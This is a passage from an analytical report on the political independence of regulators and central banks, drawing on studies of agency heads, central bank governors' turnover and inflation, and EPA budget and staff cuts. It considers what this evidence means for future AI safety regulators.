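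The studies also measured different things. Maggetti's scores for de facto independence include contacts with politicians, influence over the budget and outside influence on the rules themselves. Hanretty and Koop counted departures of agency heads. A law that fixes the head's term could easily reduce departures without stopping a minister from telephoning every week. If so, Hanretty and Koop's result holds for job security but is weaker evidence about daily decisions. They suggest another reason, which is that independence changes over time and their scores average it over an agency's whole life.

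### What ministers did with their powers

Another way to study independence is to count how often ministers use the powers the law leaves them. Thatcher did this for competition authorities and market regulators in Britain, France, Germany and Italy between 1990 and 2001. He found no formal dismissals. Between 13 and 17 per cent of senior regulators in each country resigned early, often for personal reasons or to take another attractive post. Senior members of competition authorities served an average of 5.3 years in Italy and 7.7 in Germany, well above the average for ministers.

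Ministers also rarely overruled decisions. Germany's economics minister can allow a merger that the Federal Cartel Office has blocked, but ministers used this power only six times between 1973 and 2000. They never used it after 1989, although the office blocked 37 mergers between 1990 and 2000. In Britain, the minister rejected the Office of Fair Trading's advice on whether to refer a merger for investigation in 14 cases between 1990 and 1997.

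This record is encouraging but inconclusive. A minister has no need to overrule a regulator that avoids unwelcome decisions, and the 37 blocked mergers were only 0.2 per cent of those that companies notified. The Cartel Office may have picked cases in which it expected no political trouble. Thatcher points to money as a possible means of control. France's competition council had 110 staff and spent €1.9 million in 2000, while its British counterparts had 547 staff and spent €68.6 million. Ministers may also have found restraint easier while many of the agencies were new and governments were still proud of them. Rangoni and Thatcher found many attempts to take powers back over the following two decades.

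Italy was the exception on appointments, as 73 per cent of its senior regulators had a publicly known party affiliation, compared with 46 per cent in France and none in Britain. Italian ministers therefore had less reason to use their other powers over regulators.

Latin American governments created or reformed many regulators in the 1990s, and almost all the laws included rules meant to protect the regulators from political pressure. In *Delegation, Presidential Regimes, and Latin American Regulatory Agencies*, Jordana and Ramió compared the fixed terms of telecoms and financial regulators' heads with the time they served, and found that the heads systematically resigned before their terms ended. Hanretty and Koop cite this work as evidence that Latin American regulators are less independent on average than European ones, and note that the gap is consistent with the difference in the rule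 of law between the two regions.

A fixed term protects a regulator's head only if the head wants to stay and can bear the pressure. Steen Gade, who ran Denmark's environment agency, resigned two years after a centre-right government took office because he thought it wanted to deprive environmental work of money, and no minister had to break the law for him to leave.

### Party ties and the choice of heads

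A government has the most reason to remove the head of a regulator when that person belongs to a rival party. Ennser-Jedenastik used this to test legal protection more directly. He traced the careers of about 300 heads of 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries from 2000 to 2013 and searched their biographies for party ties, such as a past candidacy or a job as a politician's aide. About a third had such ties. He then estimated how a head's risk of losing the job depended on those ties and on the legal rules for appointing and removing heads.

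In an agency with average legal protection, a head with ties to an opposition party was 3.8 times as likely to lose the job after one year as a head with no party ties. The ratio fell to 2.3 after two years and 1.7 after three, and there was no clear difference by the fifth year. Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that heads with opposition ties build a reputation over time and that governments then rely less on party ties to judge them.

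Strong legal protection largely removed this early penalty. One year into the job, the penalty applied only in agencies that scored below 49 out of 100 on the legal index, where almost two thirds of all heads worked. This is better evidence that legal protection works than a count of departures, because it concerns the people a government has a political reason to remove. But the numbers are small. By the third year, only 15 heads with opposition ties worked in agencies where the penalty still applied.

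Ennser-Jedenastik also found that heads with ties to a governing party did not last longer than heads with no party, so governments seem to remove opponents more than they protect friends. In the first three years or so, the heads of agencies with strong legal protection faced a higher overall risk of removal than others. He thinks greater public attention may explain this but has no data to test this explanation.

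When the law protects agency heads from removal, governments can also respond by appointing their allies. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined about 700 appointments of heads, deputies and board members between 1996 and 2013. In the fifth of appointments with the least legal protection, 14 per cent of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35 per cent in the fifth with the most. After controls for the agency's size and age, the country's rule of law and other factors, the estimated probability of appointing a government ally rose from 3 per cent where legal protection was weakest to between 26 and 28 per cent where it was strongest.

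This is probably because a minister who cannot give an agency orders or easily dismiss its head has a stronger reason to appoint someone who already agrees with the government. The pattern might instead arise because countries with heavy party patronage write stronger laws to reassure investors. Patronage does vary widely, since half of the Austrian appointees had ties to a governing party and none of the Danish or Finnish ones did. But the link with legal protection remained after Ennser-Jedenastik controlled for differences between countries, which makes this second explanation less likely.

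The finding calls for some caution because his earlier dataset, which covered only agency heads, showed hardly any difference, with government allies holding 20 per cent of the posts in weakly protected agencies and 23 per cent in strongly protected ones. If the larger study is right, however, part of the benefit that Hanretty and Koop attribute to the law could come from ministers not wanting to remove people they had carefully chosen.

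### The state as owner and regulator

Political pressure is hardest to resist when the government owns part of a company that the regulator supervises. Before European countries created independent regulators, ministers often appointed the heads of state-owned telephone and energy companies and protected those companies from competition. In return, the companies preserved jobs and sometimes gave money to the ministers' parties, as Thatcher describes. Selling shares in such a company does not end the relationship at once. New competitors may suspect that the government still favours the old monopoly, and Ennser-Jedenastik gives this as one reason governments grant utility regulators more legal independence than most other regulators.

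These interests conflicted in Portugal in December 2006, when the energy regulator, ERSE, proposed letting electricity network charges rise by up to 16 per cent. The socialist government capped the increase at 6 per cent with a decree that many people believed broke European law. ERSE's head, Jorge Vasconcelos, offered his resignation the same day, and the government dismissed him immediately so that he could not appear before a parliamentary committee. Two weeks later it replaced him with an economics professor who had served in earlier socialist governments.

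The government said it wanted to protect consumers, and voters do dislike higher bills. But it also owned shares in Energias de Portugal, the main electricity company, whose share price rose by 2.4 per cent after the resignation. A cap on charges should normally hurt such a company, so investors may have expected it to do better under a new regulator, though one share price movement is weak evidence of that. It is clearer that the government had interests both as the voters' representative and as an owner, and that the regulator's proposal conflicted with at least one of them.

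The chairman of Portugal's competition authority, Abel Mateus, similarly argued with ministers over his aggressive action against formerly state-owned utilities, and the government declined to reappoint him. The two cases involved different laws and different ways of removing the head of a regulator, but both disputes concerned companies with long ties to the state.

Regulators elsewhere in Europe avoided such open conflicts partly by demanding less of companies. Thatcher found that they did not try to break up British Telecom, France Télécom or Deutsche Telekom, and concentrated on controlling prices and competitors' access to the networks. Companies still resisted in Germany, where about 80 per cent of the telecoms regulator's decisions ended up in court. Fighting a regulator openly in court is healthier than privately lobbying a minister who holds the state's shares in the company.

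### Whether independence improves results

Independence reduces democratic control over a regulator, so its supporters usually argue that it leads to better regulation. *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Guidi, 2015) tested this for competition authorities in 27 European Union countries from 1993 to 2009. These authorities make a good comparison because they enforce very similar rules, but the law protects their independence to very different degrees.

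Guidi scored the independence of each country's authority every year from 34 legal features, and gave a zero to countries with no independent authority. He expected foreign companies to invest more where they trusted the authority not to favour local firms, and prices to be lower where companies feared punishment for price-fixing. He found that countries with more independent authorities did not attract significantly more foreign investment, and that their consumer prices did not behave significantly differently.

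The test was demanding because price-fixing in a few industries hardly shows in a country's overall inflation rate, which depends on billions of transactions. Guidi's model also explained foreign investment poorly. Almost none of the economic and political factors he included had a significant effect, so the lack of one for independence is weak evidence that independence doesn't affect investment. He controlled for many features of each country but not the rule of law, and omitting it can hide an effect, as it did in Hanretty and Koop's raw comparison.

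Guidi accepts that practical independence may matter more than legal independence, or that its benefits may appear in other figures, but he argues that even then people have greatly overestimated the power of independence. This is a fair criticism of those who promise that a new agency will bring in investors. It applies less to a safety regulator, whose purpose is to prevent accidents and whose success can't be measured by the inflation rate. Gilardi and Maggetti describe the effect of independence on regulators' performance as largely unknown, partly because regulators' goals are often too vague to measure.

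### Cause and effect

Countries where politicians respect regulators may also write stronger laws for them. If so, that respect would explain both the strong laws and the long careers, and copying the laws would not help another country. Hanretty and Koop's regression cannot rule this out, because governments did not choose at random which regulators to protect.

Ennser-Jedenastik found that countries with a stronger rule of law tend to give their regulators weaker legal protection, which does not fit the argument that respect for law in general produces strong statutes. Some governments may write strong statutes because they are distrusted. If so, the regulators with the best legal protection are also under the most pressure, and a comparison of regulators would understate how much the law helps.

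Respect for regulators can also vary within a country, which a national rule-of-law score does not capture. Politicians may give strong protection to agencies whose work is uncontroversial, and leave them alone for the same reason. Ennser-Jedenastik tested this and found that the level of political conflict over a policy did not explain why agency heads left.

Pressure from investors is harder to rule out as an explanation for regulators' independence in practice. Governments protect energy and telecoms regulators by law because those sectors need private money, and the same need gives ministers a reason not to interfere. Hanretty and Koop did not measure this pressure. If it accounts for much of the regulators' independence, a safety regulator could have the same statute as an energy regulator but much less freedom, because fewer investors would object when a minister interfered.

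It is also uncertain whether legal independence came before independence in practice. Hanretty and Koop compared one legal score for each agency with careers spanning decades, although many of the laws changed in the 1990s. A parliament sometimes writes into law a freedom an agency already has. After the head of Norway's financial regulator resigned in 1992, for example, the government appointed a successor only once parliament had reaffirmed the agency's independence. To separate the effect of a law from the circumstances that produced it, researchers need to observe the same institution before and after the law changes, and under several governments.

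## What the replacement of central bank governors shows

That kind of comparison is easier with central banks than with most public bodies. Nearly every country has one, researchers have recorded when governors took and left office as far back as 1950, and many governments have rewritten their central bank laws since the 1980s. A central bank also has a single governor and a stated goal, and anyone can check its results in the inflation figures that statistical offices publish every month.

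Politicians have a reason to interfere with this work, because low interest rates make the economy grow faster for a while and the inflation they cause tends to arrive later, perhaps after an election. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, 2023) recounts how President Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, to lower rates in 1971. Nixon won re-election the next year, and the low rates helped to fuel the high inflation of the 1970s. Most central banks decide through a board or committee, but politicians direct their pressure at the governor. A later version of the paper (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) cites Drechsel's finding that 92 per cent of US presidents' meetings with Federal Reserve officials were with the chair.

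### Law, turnover and inflation

Cukierman and colleagues compared their measures of independence with inflation, decade by decade. A few countries had three-digit inflation and would have dominated the results, so the researchers converted inflation into the share of its value that money loses in a year:

D = π / (1 + π)

Here π is the inflation rate. At 100 per cent inflation, π is 1, prices double, money loses half its value and D is 0.5.

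In industrial countries, central banks with stronger legal protection had lower inflation. Moving from Belgium's law (0.17 on the legal index) to West Germany's (0.69) would lower inflation from 7.5 per cent to about 4 per cent. In developing countries the law made no measurable difference, but inflation was higher where governors were replaced more often. Replacing the governor every two years instead of every five would raise inflation from 11 per cent to about 23 per cent. Turnover did not predict higher inflation in industrial countries, where no government changed governors more than once every five years on average.

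In industrial countries, the link between legal independence and inflation came entirely from the limits on lending to the government. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal contributed nothing significant, and neither did the bank's stated objectives or its legal say over policy. One likely reason is that a lending limit forbids the act by which a government makes its central bank cause inflation, whereas a fixed term only makes the governor harder to remove. The legal term did little even to keep governors in office, since it and the decade together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in turnover.

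Some countries did not fit the pattern. Japan had one of the weakest central bank laws in the industrial world, at 0.18, yet its inflation averaged 3 per cent in the 1980s. Its finance ministry had a strong influence over the bank but was unusually hostile to inflation. Independence matters little when politicians share the goal the bank was given. Iceland had the lowest turnover of governors and the highest inflation of any industrial country, but its governors were probably compliant. Among developing countries, the law showed no effect on inflation even in those that seldom replaced their governors.

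### Whether inflation costs governors their jobs

High turnover and high inflation may go together because governments that often replace governors get pliable ones. But a government may also dismiss a governor because inflation is high, either to punish the governor or to shift the blame. In that case turnover is a result of inflation as well as a cause, and a simple comparison of the two exaggerates the damage from interference.

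Cukierman and colleagues saw this problem and tested whether each variable in one decade predicted the other in the next. Both did:

- D now = 0.02 + 0.79 × D last decade + 0.17 × TOR last decade
- TOR now = 0.09 + 0.54 × D last decade + 0.43 × TOR last decade

Two hypothetical countries each replace their governors every five years, so TOR is 0.2 in both. Inflation is 11 per cent (D = 0.10) in the first and 43 per cent (D = 0.30) in the second. For the next decade, the second equation predicts a TOR of 0.23 in the first country and 0.34 in the second. Governors would then last more than four years in the first but only about three in the second. The extra turnover would raise D by about 0.02 in the following decade. Cukierman and colleagues called this a vicious circle, which appeared in developing countries but not in industrial ones.

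They also tried to isolate the effect of turnover by predicting turnover from earlier data and using only the predicted part. The effect on inflation grew. But the test is weaker than it looks, because the earlier data included the previous decade's inflation, which influences current inflation directly, as their first equation shows.

In *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007), Dreher, Sturm and de Haan used a larger dataset, covering governors' terms in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004, to estimate the probability that a country would replace its governor in a given year. Higher inflation raised that probability. Once they allowed for inflation's effect on turnover, they found no significant relationship between turnover and inflation across countries. They concluded that the turnover rate of governors (TOR) is a poor indicator of independence.

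The results for developing countries also depend on a few extreme cases. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) used new turnover data that extended into the 1990s and found that TOR often lost its significance once the model included other explanations. Where TOR remained significant, it did so only when the sample included high-inflation countries. Argentina and Brazil may be among these countries. In Cukierman's tables, they had the two highest turnover rates between 1950 and 1989, at 0.93 and 0.68, and both had three-digit inflation in the 1980s. Two such countries can change the slope of a regression line even if turnover has little relation to inflation everywhere else.

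This evidence shows only that a count of departures cannot distinguish political interference from a governor's failure. It does not show that interference is harmless. The same problem would arise if the head of a safety regulator left after a serious accident, since the departure might be fair accountability or a convenient way to remove a critic.

The timing of departures helps somewhat in judging whether politics or inflation led to them. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan found that elections and political instability also made replacement more likely. In 2010 they found the same for governors who left before the end of their legal term, which makes ordinary retirement an unlikely explanation. Cukierman and Webb (1995) had measured political vulnerability (VUL) by counting how often a governor was replaced soon after a political change. Inflation distorts VUL less than it distorts a count of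 all replacements, because high inflation can lead to a governor's dismissal in any month. Some distortion remains, because high inflation also makes governments lose elections.

### Why governors left and who replaced them

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by finding out why each governor left. Vuletin and Zhu found that early removals and the appointment of government allies raised inflation, while routine replacements at the end of a term did not.

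In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) applied the idea to 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They first set aside every change that followed clear rules, if news reports mentioned neither official displeasure with the old governor nor political favour towards the new one. All three then independently read the news coverage of the remaining cases. They excluded departures they agreed were due to a personal scandal and classified the rest as politically motivated.

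India's change of governor in 2016 counts as political, although Raghuram Rajan served his full term. Earlier governors had routinely received two-year extensions, and Rajan faced public attacks in the weeks before he left. Argentina's change in 2023 counts as political because the new governor was an ally of the incoming economy minister. By contrast, the head of the Swiss central bank resigned in 2012 after a controversy over his wife's currency purchases, and the researchers treated that as a scandal without a policy motive. They did the same for Turkey's Hafize Gaye Erkan, who left in 2024 amid reports, which the bank denied, that her father had interfered in its work. The deputy governor took over in both Switzerland and Turkey, which supports the researchers' classification.

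They classified 50 of the 132 changes as political, and 45 of those took place in emerging markets. In four countries at least three quarters of all changes were political, while eleven countries had none. The new governors also had different backgrounds:

| | Politically motivated changes (50) | Other changes (82) |
|---|---|---|
| Average tenure of the outgoing governor | 3.4 years | 6.1 years |
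| New governor promoted from within the bank | 15 | 43 |
| New governor has a PhD | 17 | 50 |
| New governor belongs to a political party | 15 | 4 |
| New governor holds unorthodox views | 18 | 10 |

An "unorthodox" governor here is one who favours unconventional tools, follows rules more loosely and is willing to coordinate with the finance ministry.

Bolhuis and colleagues estimated the effect of a political change by comparing countries that had just announced one with countries that had no change of governor around that time. They adjusted for recent inflation, growth, exchange rates and interest rates, because a government might replace its governor when the economy is already shifting. They left out wars, fixed exchange rates and periods of IMF emergency lending. In the two years after a political change, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose, while other changes of governor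 had no notable effect on interest rates. Growth also picked up, so the politicians got some of what they wanted. The average rise in inflation in the first year was significant, but the inflation estimates have wide margins of error.

When inflation turned out one percentage point higher than professional forecasters expected, they raised their inflation forecast for the coming year by 0.79 points under a politically appointed governor, compared with 0.36 under other governors. They also expected political appointees to raise interest rates less when inflation rose.

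Most of the damage came from the unorthodox appointees. After such an appointment, long-term inflation expectations rose by about one percentage point relative to similar countries over two years. They hardly moved when a political change brought in an orthodox governor. This suggests that a government can push a governor out without much lasting harm if it replaces them with someone credible. But the researchers used press coverage from a governor's whole term to decide who was unorthodox. A governor who tolerated high inflation was probably more likely to get the label, so part of the difference may come from how governors were classified. The finding is also based on only 18 appointments.

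### Political appointments after legal reform

Ioannidou and colleagues studied the choice of new governors rather than the departure of old ones. The 2025 version of their paper covers 317 appointments in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020, and they apply three tests to each. The first is whether the governor had a close tie to the government, such as a recent job in it, a relative in the ruling party or a shared ideology. The second is whether the international press described the appointment as an attempt to weaken the bank's independence. For the third, they asked 587 academic economists whether each governor in the economist's country was politically independent when appointed, and 262 replied.

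A governor gets 1 for each test passed and 0 for each test failed, and the score is the average. A former minister whom both the press and the experts considered independent would score 0.67. The mean score was 0.55, and only about a third of governors passed every test.

The first test is the most debatable, because a governor who shares the government's outlook will not necessarily obey it. Ideological ties were the most common kind, at 45 per cent of appointments. A tie to one government can also make a governor an opponent of the next. Greece's Yannis Stournaras fails the test because he moved from the finance ministry to the central bank in 2014. Prosecutors later charged his wife, whom a court eventually cleared, and many observers saw the case as an attempt to make him resign.

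The combined score was nonetheless consistent with later opinions about how independently governors had behaved in office. When governors scored one standard deviation higher, equivalent to passing slightly more than one extra test, inflation during their tenure was 0.46 percentage points lower and the probability of a government debt crisis was 4.1 percentage points lower. Ioannidou and colleagues do not treat this as proof of cause, since governments may make more political appointments when inflation and debt are already a problem.

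Their most important result is that stronger central bank laws did not lead to more independent appointments, even when the reforms dealt specifically with how governments appoint and dismiss governors. Such reforms were associated with more political appointments where the bank had gained the power to set monetary policy by itself. Ennser-Jedenastik found much the same among European regulators.

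In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) named this kind of evasion the "seesaw effect". If a reform blocks one way of getting a result but the balance of political power stays the same, politicians look for another. If the law prevents dismissals, appointments become more important, and if it protects appointments too, politicians may put pressure on the budget.

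On this reasoning, legal reform should achieve little where politicians already respect the central bank, because there is not much interference to prevent, or where they can ignore or rewrite the law at will. It should achieve the most where politicians are tempted to interfere but someone can stop them. In support of this last point, Ioannidou and colleagues found that the tendency to make political appointments after a reform was weaker in countries that were joining the European Union or borrowing from the IMF, where outsiders could punish interference.

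Other research is more favourable to legal reform. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* (Jung, Romelli and Farvaque) studied 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that reforms increasing independence improved both the discipline and the credibility of monetary policy. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) found that such reforms affect inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. However, a well-known comparison had found lower inflation in countries with stronger laws, and when Ioannidou and colleagues added more countries and years to it, the correlation fell almost to zero. The two sets of findings are compatible if a better law gradually improves a country's results compared with its own past, but differences between countries still depend mostly on how their governments behave.

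### Turkey's governors since 2019

In the 1980s, Turkey's central bank law scored 0.46 on Cukierman's index of legal independence, almost the same as the United States at 0.48. But Turkish governors lasted only two and a half years on average between 1950 and 1989, and Turkey's inflation was far higher than America's.

EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) describes what happened in Turkey after a new constitution gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan wider powers. In 2018 he issued a decree that deleted the governor's five-year term from the central bank law. In July 2019 he dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who had refused to lower interest rates. Erdoğan dismissed the replacement, Murat Uysal, after 16 months. Naci Ağbal took over in November 2020 and lost the job in March 2021. Inflation averaged 14 per cent in 2017–2018 and 63 per cent in 2022–2023.

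The legal protection evidently had some force, since Erdoğan removed it before he removed the governor, but one person could change the text it depended on. Losing the protection would hardly have changed the bank's score on a legal index. Replacing a five-year term with one at the president's discretion lowers a bank's total by only 0.025 on Cukierman's scale from 0 to 1.

The usual measures of turnover give very different results for Turkey. Uysal and Ağbal served an average of about ten months, which gives a turnover rate (TOR) of 1.2 governors a year, higher than Argentina's from 1950 to 1989. The political vulnerability index (VUL) would miss all three dismissals, because it counts only governors replaced soon after a change of government, and the same president was in power throughout.

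The known motive also helps with the problem of reverse causation. Erdoğan removed Çetinkaya in 2019 for keeping interest rates too high, not for failing to control prices. Without knowing this, a researcher using a statistical model might attribute the dismissal to inflation, which was already high. It is harder to say how much of the later inflation resulted from the dismissals, because prices rose quickly in most countries after the pandemic, though very few had increases as fast as Turkey's.

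Argentina's president forced out the central bank governor without changing the law that protected him. The governor could be removed only for cause, the kind of protection at issue in the US Supreme Court's ruling on Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, and a commission had to consent. In January 2010 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner broke the law by dismissing the governor, Martín Redrado, without that consent, because he refused to use the bank's reserves to pay foreign debt. The protection let Redrado go to court, but he resigned 22 days after being dismissed.

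According to EconoFact, the central banks of Turkey and Argentina both scored considerably higher for legal independence than New Zealand's, which had much lower inflation. New Zealand's government ranked near the top of a World Bank measure of effectiveness, while the other two governments ranked near the middle. In a comparison of 150 countries from 2000 to 2023, those with more effective governments had lower inflation even after accounting for differences in central bank law. This matches what Hanretty and Koop found for the rule of law and European regulators. The causes are hard to separate, though, because a president who dismisses three governors in two years also makes the government less effective.

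### How far the analogy extends to AI regulators

Much of the evidence on central banks exists because inflation is easy to measure and governments broadly agree on how much of it they want. The British government sets a target of 2 per cent and leaves the Bank of England to meet it. There is no equivalent figure for AI safety. A legislature can tell a regulator to prevent serious harm, but serious accidents may be so rare that several years without one reveal little about whether the regulator is doing its job. When a government replaces a central bank governor for political reasons, the effect on inflation begins to show within about a year. A government that replaced the head of an AI regulator and relaxed its tests could cite the absence of accidents in its defence for much longer.

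Financial markets would also do less to protect an AI regulator than a central bank. Investors who hold a government's bonds lose money when inflation rises, so they have a reason to care who runs the central bank. Ioannidou and colleagues found that bond returns over the 11 days around the announcement of a new governor were 0.12 per cent higher when the governor scored one standard deviation higher for independence. This reaction is small, and governments continue to make political appointments despite it. The investors who watch AI most closely own shares in AI companies. They might welcome a weaker regulator because it would let those companies release products sooner and at lower cost, and share prices could then rise when a government interfered with the regulator.

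A central bank's main decision is also unusually visible. It announces an interest rate, so a governor who gives way to a president has to do so in public. An AI regulator may test models, investigate incidents, write rules and decide whom to fine. A minister could delay one report or discourage one investigation without removing the regulator's head or affecting its other work, and a study like those of governors' careers would not detect the interference.

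Since the financial crisis of 2008, central banks have taken on more tasks, including bank supervision and crisis management. Ioannidou and colleagues expect these powers to attract more lobbying from the financial industry and to give governments more reason to appoint allies. If they are right, a regulator with many tasks faces more pressure than a central bank that only sets interest rates, and an AI regulator would find it harder to stay independent than the record of monetary policy suggests.

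The methods transfer to an AI safety regulator better than the results do. Bolhuis and colleagues asked whether a governor's departure followed the normal rules, whether the governor had clashed with the government, and whether the successor was a political choice. The same questions apply to a regulator from the first time its head leaves, and none of them requires inflation data.

Cukierman found that limits on lending, which forbade a specific harmful act, had more effect than rules about the governor's job. This finding may also apply to AI regulators, although it comes from a single study of inflation before 1990. The equivalent would be a law that bars ministers from holding back a test result or stopping an investigation. Such a law would apply even when the minister had chosen the head of the regulator, and a breach would be easier to prove than a general loss of independence.

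## Budgets and staff losses at environmental regulators

Unlike most regulators, central banks are protected from budget cuts because they earn their own income, mainly from interest on the assets they hold. A government can weaken other regulators through their budgets without removing their heads or changing their legal powers. Environmental agencies provide much of the evidence for this, because they need many inspectors and publish counts of inspections, court cases and fines.

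### From a smaller budget to weaker enforcement

Nash, Ruhl and Salzman describe the usual argument against cutting an environmental agency's budget, which is that an agency with less money employs fewer people, who inspect fewer sites and bring fewer cases, so companies have less to fear from breaking the law.

A cut in inspections can suddenly remove a factory's financial incentive to comply. Suppose a factory saves $50,000 a year by leaving a filter switched off, but pays a $300,000 penalty whenever an inspector catches it. If inspectors come once every four years on average, the expected penalty is $75,000 a year, so running the filter is cheaper. If a budget cut halves the number of visits, the expected penalty falls to $37,500 a year, which is less than the factory saves by leaving the filter off.

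A hiring freeze shrinks an agency more slowly than layoffs and attracts less attention. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) froze hiring in April 1982 and let its workforce shrink as people left. *Potential Impacts of Reducing the Environmental Protection Agency's Budget* (1982), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that enough people were leaving for the agency to reach its lower staff ceiling without layoffs. But top officials worried about which skills would remain, since an agency doesn't choose who leaves during a freeze. It can keep plenty of inspectors and still lose the one chemist who can interpret their samples. It may then hire contractors, but the GAO had earlier found that the EPA monitored its contractors poorly and that some might have conflicts of interest.

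A budget cut can also weaken enforcement outside the agency. American states run many federal pollution programmes with the help of EPA grants, and some told GAO that they would consider handing programmes back if the grants fell. The EPA would then have had to run those programmes itself with less money.

Reassigning senior staff, or making their jobs unpleasant enough that they resign, removes the people who know how to build a difficult case. Closing a scientific office affects future rules more than current inspections, because a regulator that cannot estimate how dangerous a chemical is will struggle to defend a limit on it. The EPA relies on the Justice Department to file its lawsuits, so a shortage of lawyers there can stop the EPA's most serious cases even if the EPA keeps all its own staff.

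### Clean air enforcement under Reagan

President Reagan's first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, used most of these methods between 1981 and 1983. *The EPA Under Siege* (Sellers, Dillon and colleagues, 2017) reports that she and the White House budget director cut the agency's budget by 21 per cent and its staff by 26 per cent in two years. Regional offices referred 79 per cent fewer civil cases to headquarters. Sellers and colleagues openly defend the agency, but GAO also reported cuts. The operating budget was 15 per cent lower in 1982 than in 1981, and the ceiling on permanent full-time staff fell from 11,063 in 1981 to 9,063 in 1983.

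Staff losses cannot explain most of the fall in referrals. If the remaining employees had each referred as many cases as before, referrals would have fallen by about 26 per cent. The actual fall implies that referrals per employee dropped by roughly 70 per cent. Gorsuch had also broken up the Office of Enforcement, and the agency withdrew 43 cases it had already sent to the Justice Department. According to GAO's *Impact of Budget Reductions on EPA Programs* (1982), the EPA said it was reassessing its referrals to streamline them.

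*Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (Wood, 1988) examined how the agency's staff responded, using data from 1977 to 1985. Wood fitted Box-Tiao models, which estimate whether a series shifts after a known event, allowing for its ordinary fluctuations. According to Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of anonymous student notes on the article, monthly counts of air pollution monitoring and of actions against violators both rose when Reagan took office, apparently because staff wanted to do as much as possible before the new leadership could stop them. Both counts stayed high for several months after he replaced the agency's top officials, and fell only when the budget cuts for fiscal year 1982 took effect.

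In March 1983 Gorsuch resigned under pressure from Congress. According to the same notes, enforcement immediately returned to its 1980 level and then kept rising. The agency could hardly have rebuilt its staff so quickly, so the remaining staff must have been capable of more than they had been doing.

Wood concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency with substantial resources and a zeal for using them. The timing suggests that cutting the agency's resources worked better than changing its leadership. But Congress had approved the 1982 cuts, and staff may have concluded that they no longer had political support. The data cannot separate the effect of losing money from the effect of losing allies in Congress. Annual figures would also have hidden the timing, because they make the agency look obedient from the start.

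Allies in Congress later helped the agency recover. Reagan proposed a further 12 per cent cut for 1983, but legislators approved only 4 per cent. Congressional investigations, leaks and press reports then exposed conflicts of interest among the agency's leaders. By late 1983, according to Sellers and colleagues, Gorsuch and 21 other political appointees had resigned, and the administration was trying to restore the agency.

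### When senior officials leave

Studies that count departures of central bank governors and agency heads miss the officials just below them, who often know the work better. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, followed the careers of more than three million American federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They left out the armed services departments and political appointees, nearly all of whom leave when the president changes.

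Most civil servants stayed in their jobs after elections, but departures rose in the Senior Executive Service, a corps of about 7,000 career managers who work directly under political appointees. In an ordinary year 7.7 per cent of these managers left, compared with 9.3 per cent in the first year of a new administration, a difference of about 110 people (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016, an earlier version of the study).

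The increase was larger in agencies whose mission conflicted with the president's politics, meaning liberal agencies under Republicans and conservative ones under Democrats. Bolton and colleagues relied on experts' ratings to classify the agencies. They also measured how much of the president's annual address to Congress concerned each agency's field, as a sign of its priority. For a senior manager, the estimated chance of leaving within three years builds up as follows:

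| Situation | Chance of leaving within three years |
|---|---|
| No change of president, no political conflict, high-priority agency | 19.75% |
| With a change of president | 21.16% |
| With a change of president and a conflicting mission | 23.98% |
| With both, in a low-priority agency | 25.85% |

In an agency with 100 senior managers, about 26 would leave in the worst case, instead of 20. The effect of political conflict disappeared after the third year and reversed for a time in second terms. Managers and appointees may have learned to work together by then, or the managers most opposed to the president may already have left. Mid-level staff were slightly less likely than usual to leave in the first year, perhaps because they hoped to get the jobs opening up above them.

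*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, studied the federal bureaucracy from 1997 to 2019 and found no political cycles in the civil service. This is largely compatible with the earlier result on senior managers, who are a tiny fraction of federal employees and would barely affect an average. Both results suggest that a change of president does not normally cause an agency to lose most of its staff, so a large loss needs another explanation, such as a cut, an offer of money to leave, or pressure on individuals.

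Officials sometimes leave before their agency's budget is cut. Steen Gade, the Danish agency head in Hanretty and Koop's study, resigned over cuts he expected. Career records would show that he resigned but not why, and budget records would not reveal the link because he left before the cuts.

### The EPA since 2025

The EPA has recently lost far more staff than an ordinary change of president would produce. In May 2025 the administrator, Lee Zeldin, said he expected staffing to return to 1980s levels (Michigan Public, 2025). In July the agency announced that its workforce would fall from 16,155 in January to 12,448, a cut of 23 per cent. According to E&E News' *EPA announces layoffs*, the agency put the saving from its reorganisation at $748.8 million. An Inside Climate News analysis, reposted on e-mc2.gr, found that the EPA lost more than 4,000 employees in the first year of President Trump's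 second term, leaving it with the fewest staff in 40 years.

Congress did not order cuts on this scale. The administration asked Congress to cut the agency's 2026 budget by more than half, but in January 2026 Congress approved about $8.8 billion, about 4 per cent less than the year before. An agency can therefore lose staff even when the legislature protects its budget.

The cuts affected the agency's scientists most. Fox 32 Chicago's *EPA’s research and development office eliminated; thousands laid off* reports that the Office of Research and Development had 1,540 positions and a structure meant to insulate it from politics. *Where the ‘Fork’ took a bite out of EPA* (Bogardus, 2026) found that 456 of the office's employees accepted the administration's offer of paid leave followed by resignation, more than in any other part of the agency. In February 2026 an internal email announced that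 the office would close and that the remaining staff would move to other offices in March, according to *EPA to formally shutter research branch* (Borst, 2026). An EPA spokesperson said that this last step involved no layoffs and would put the scientists' expertise where the law required it.

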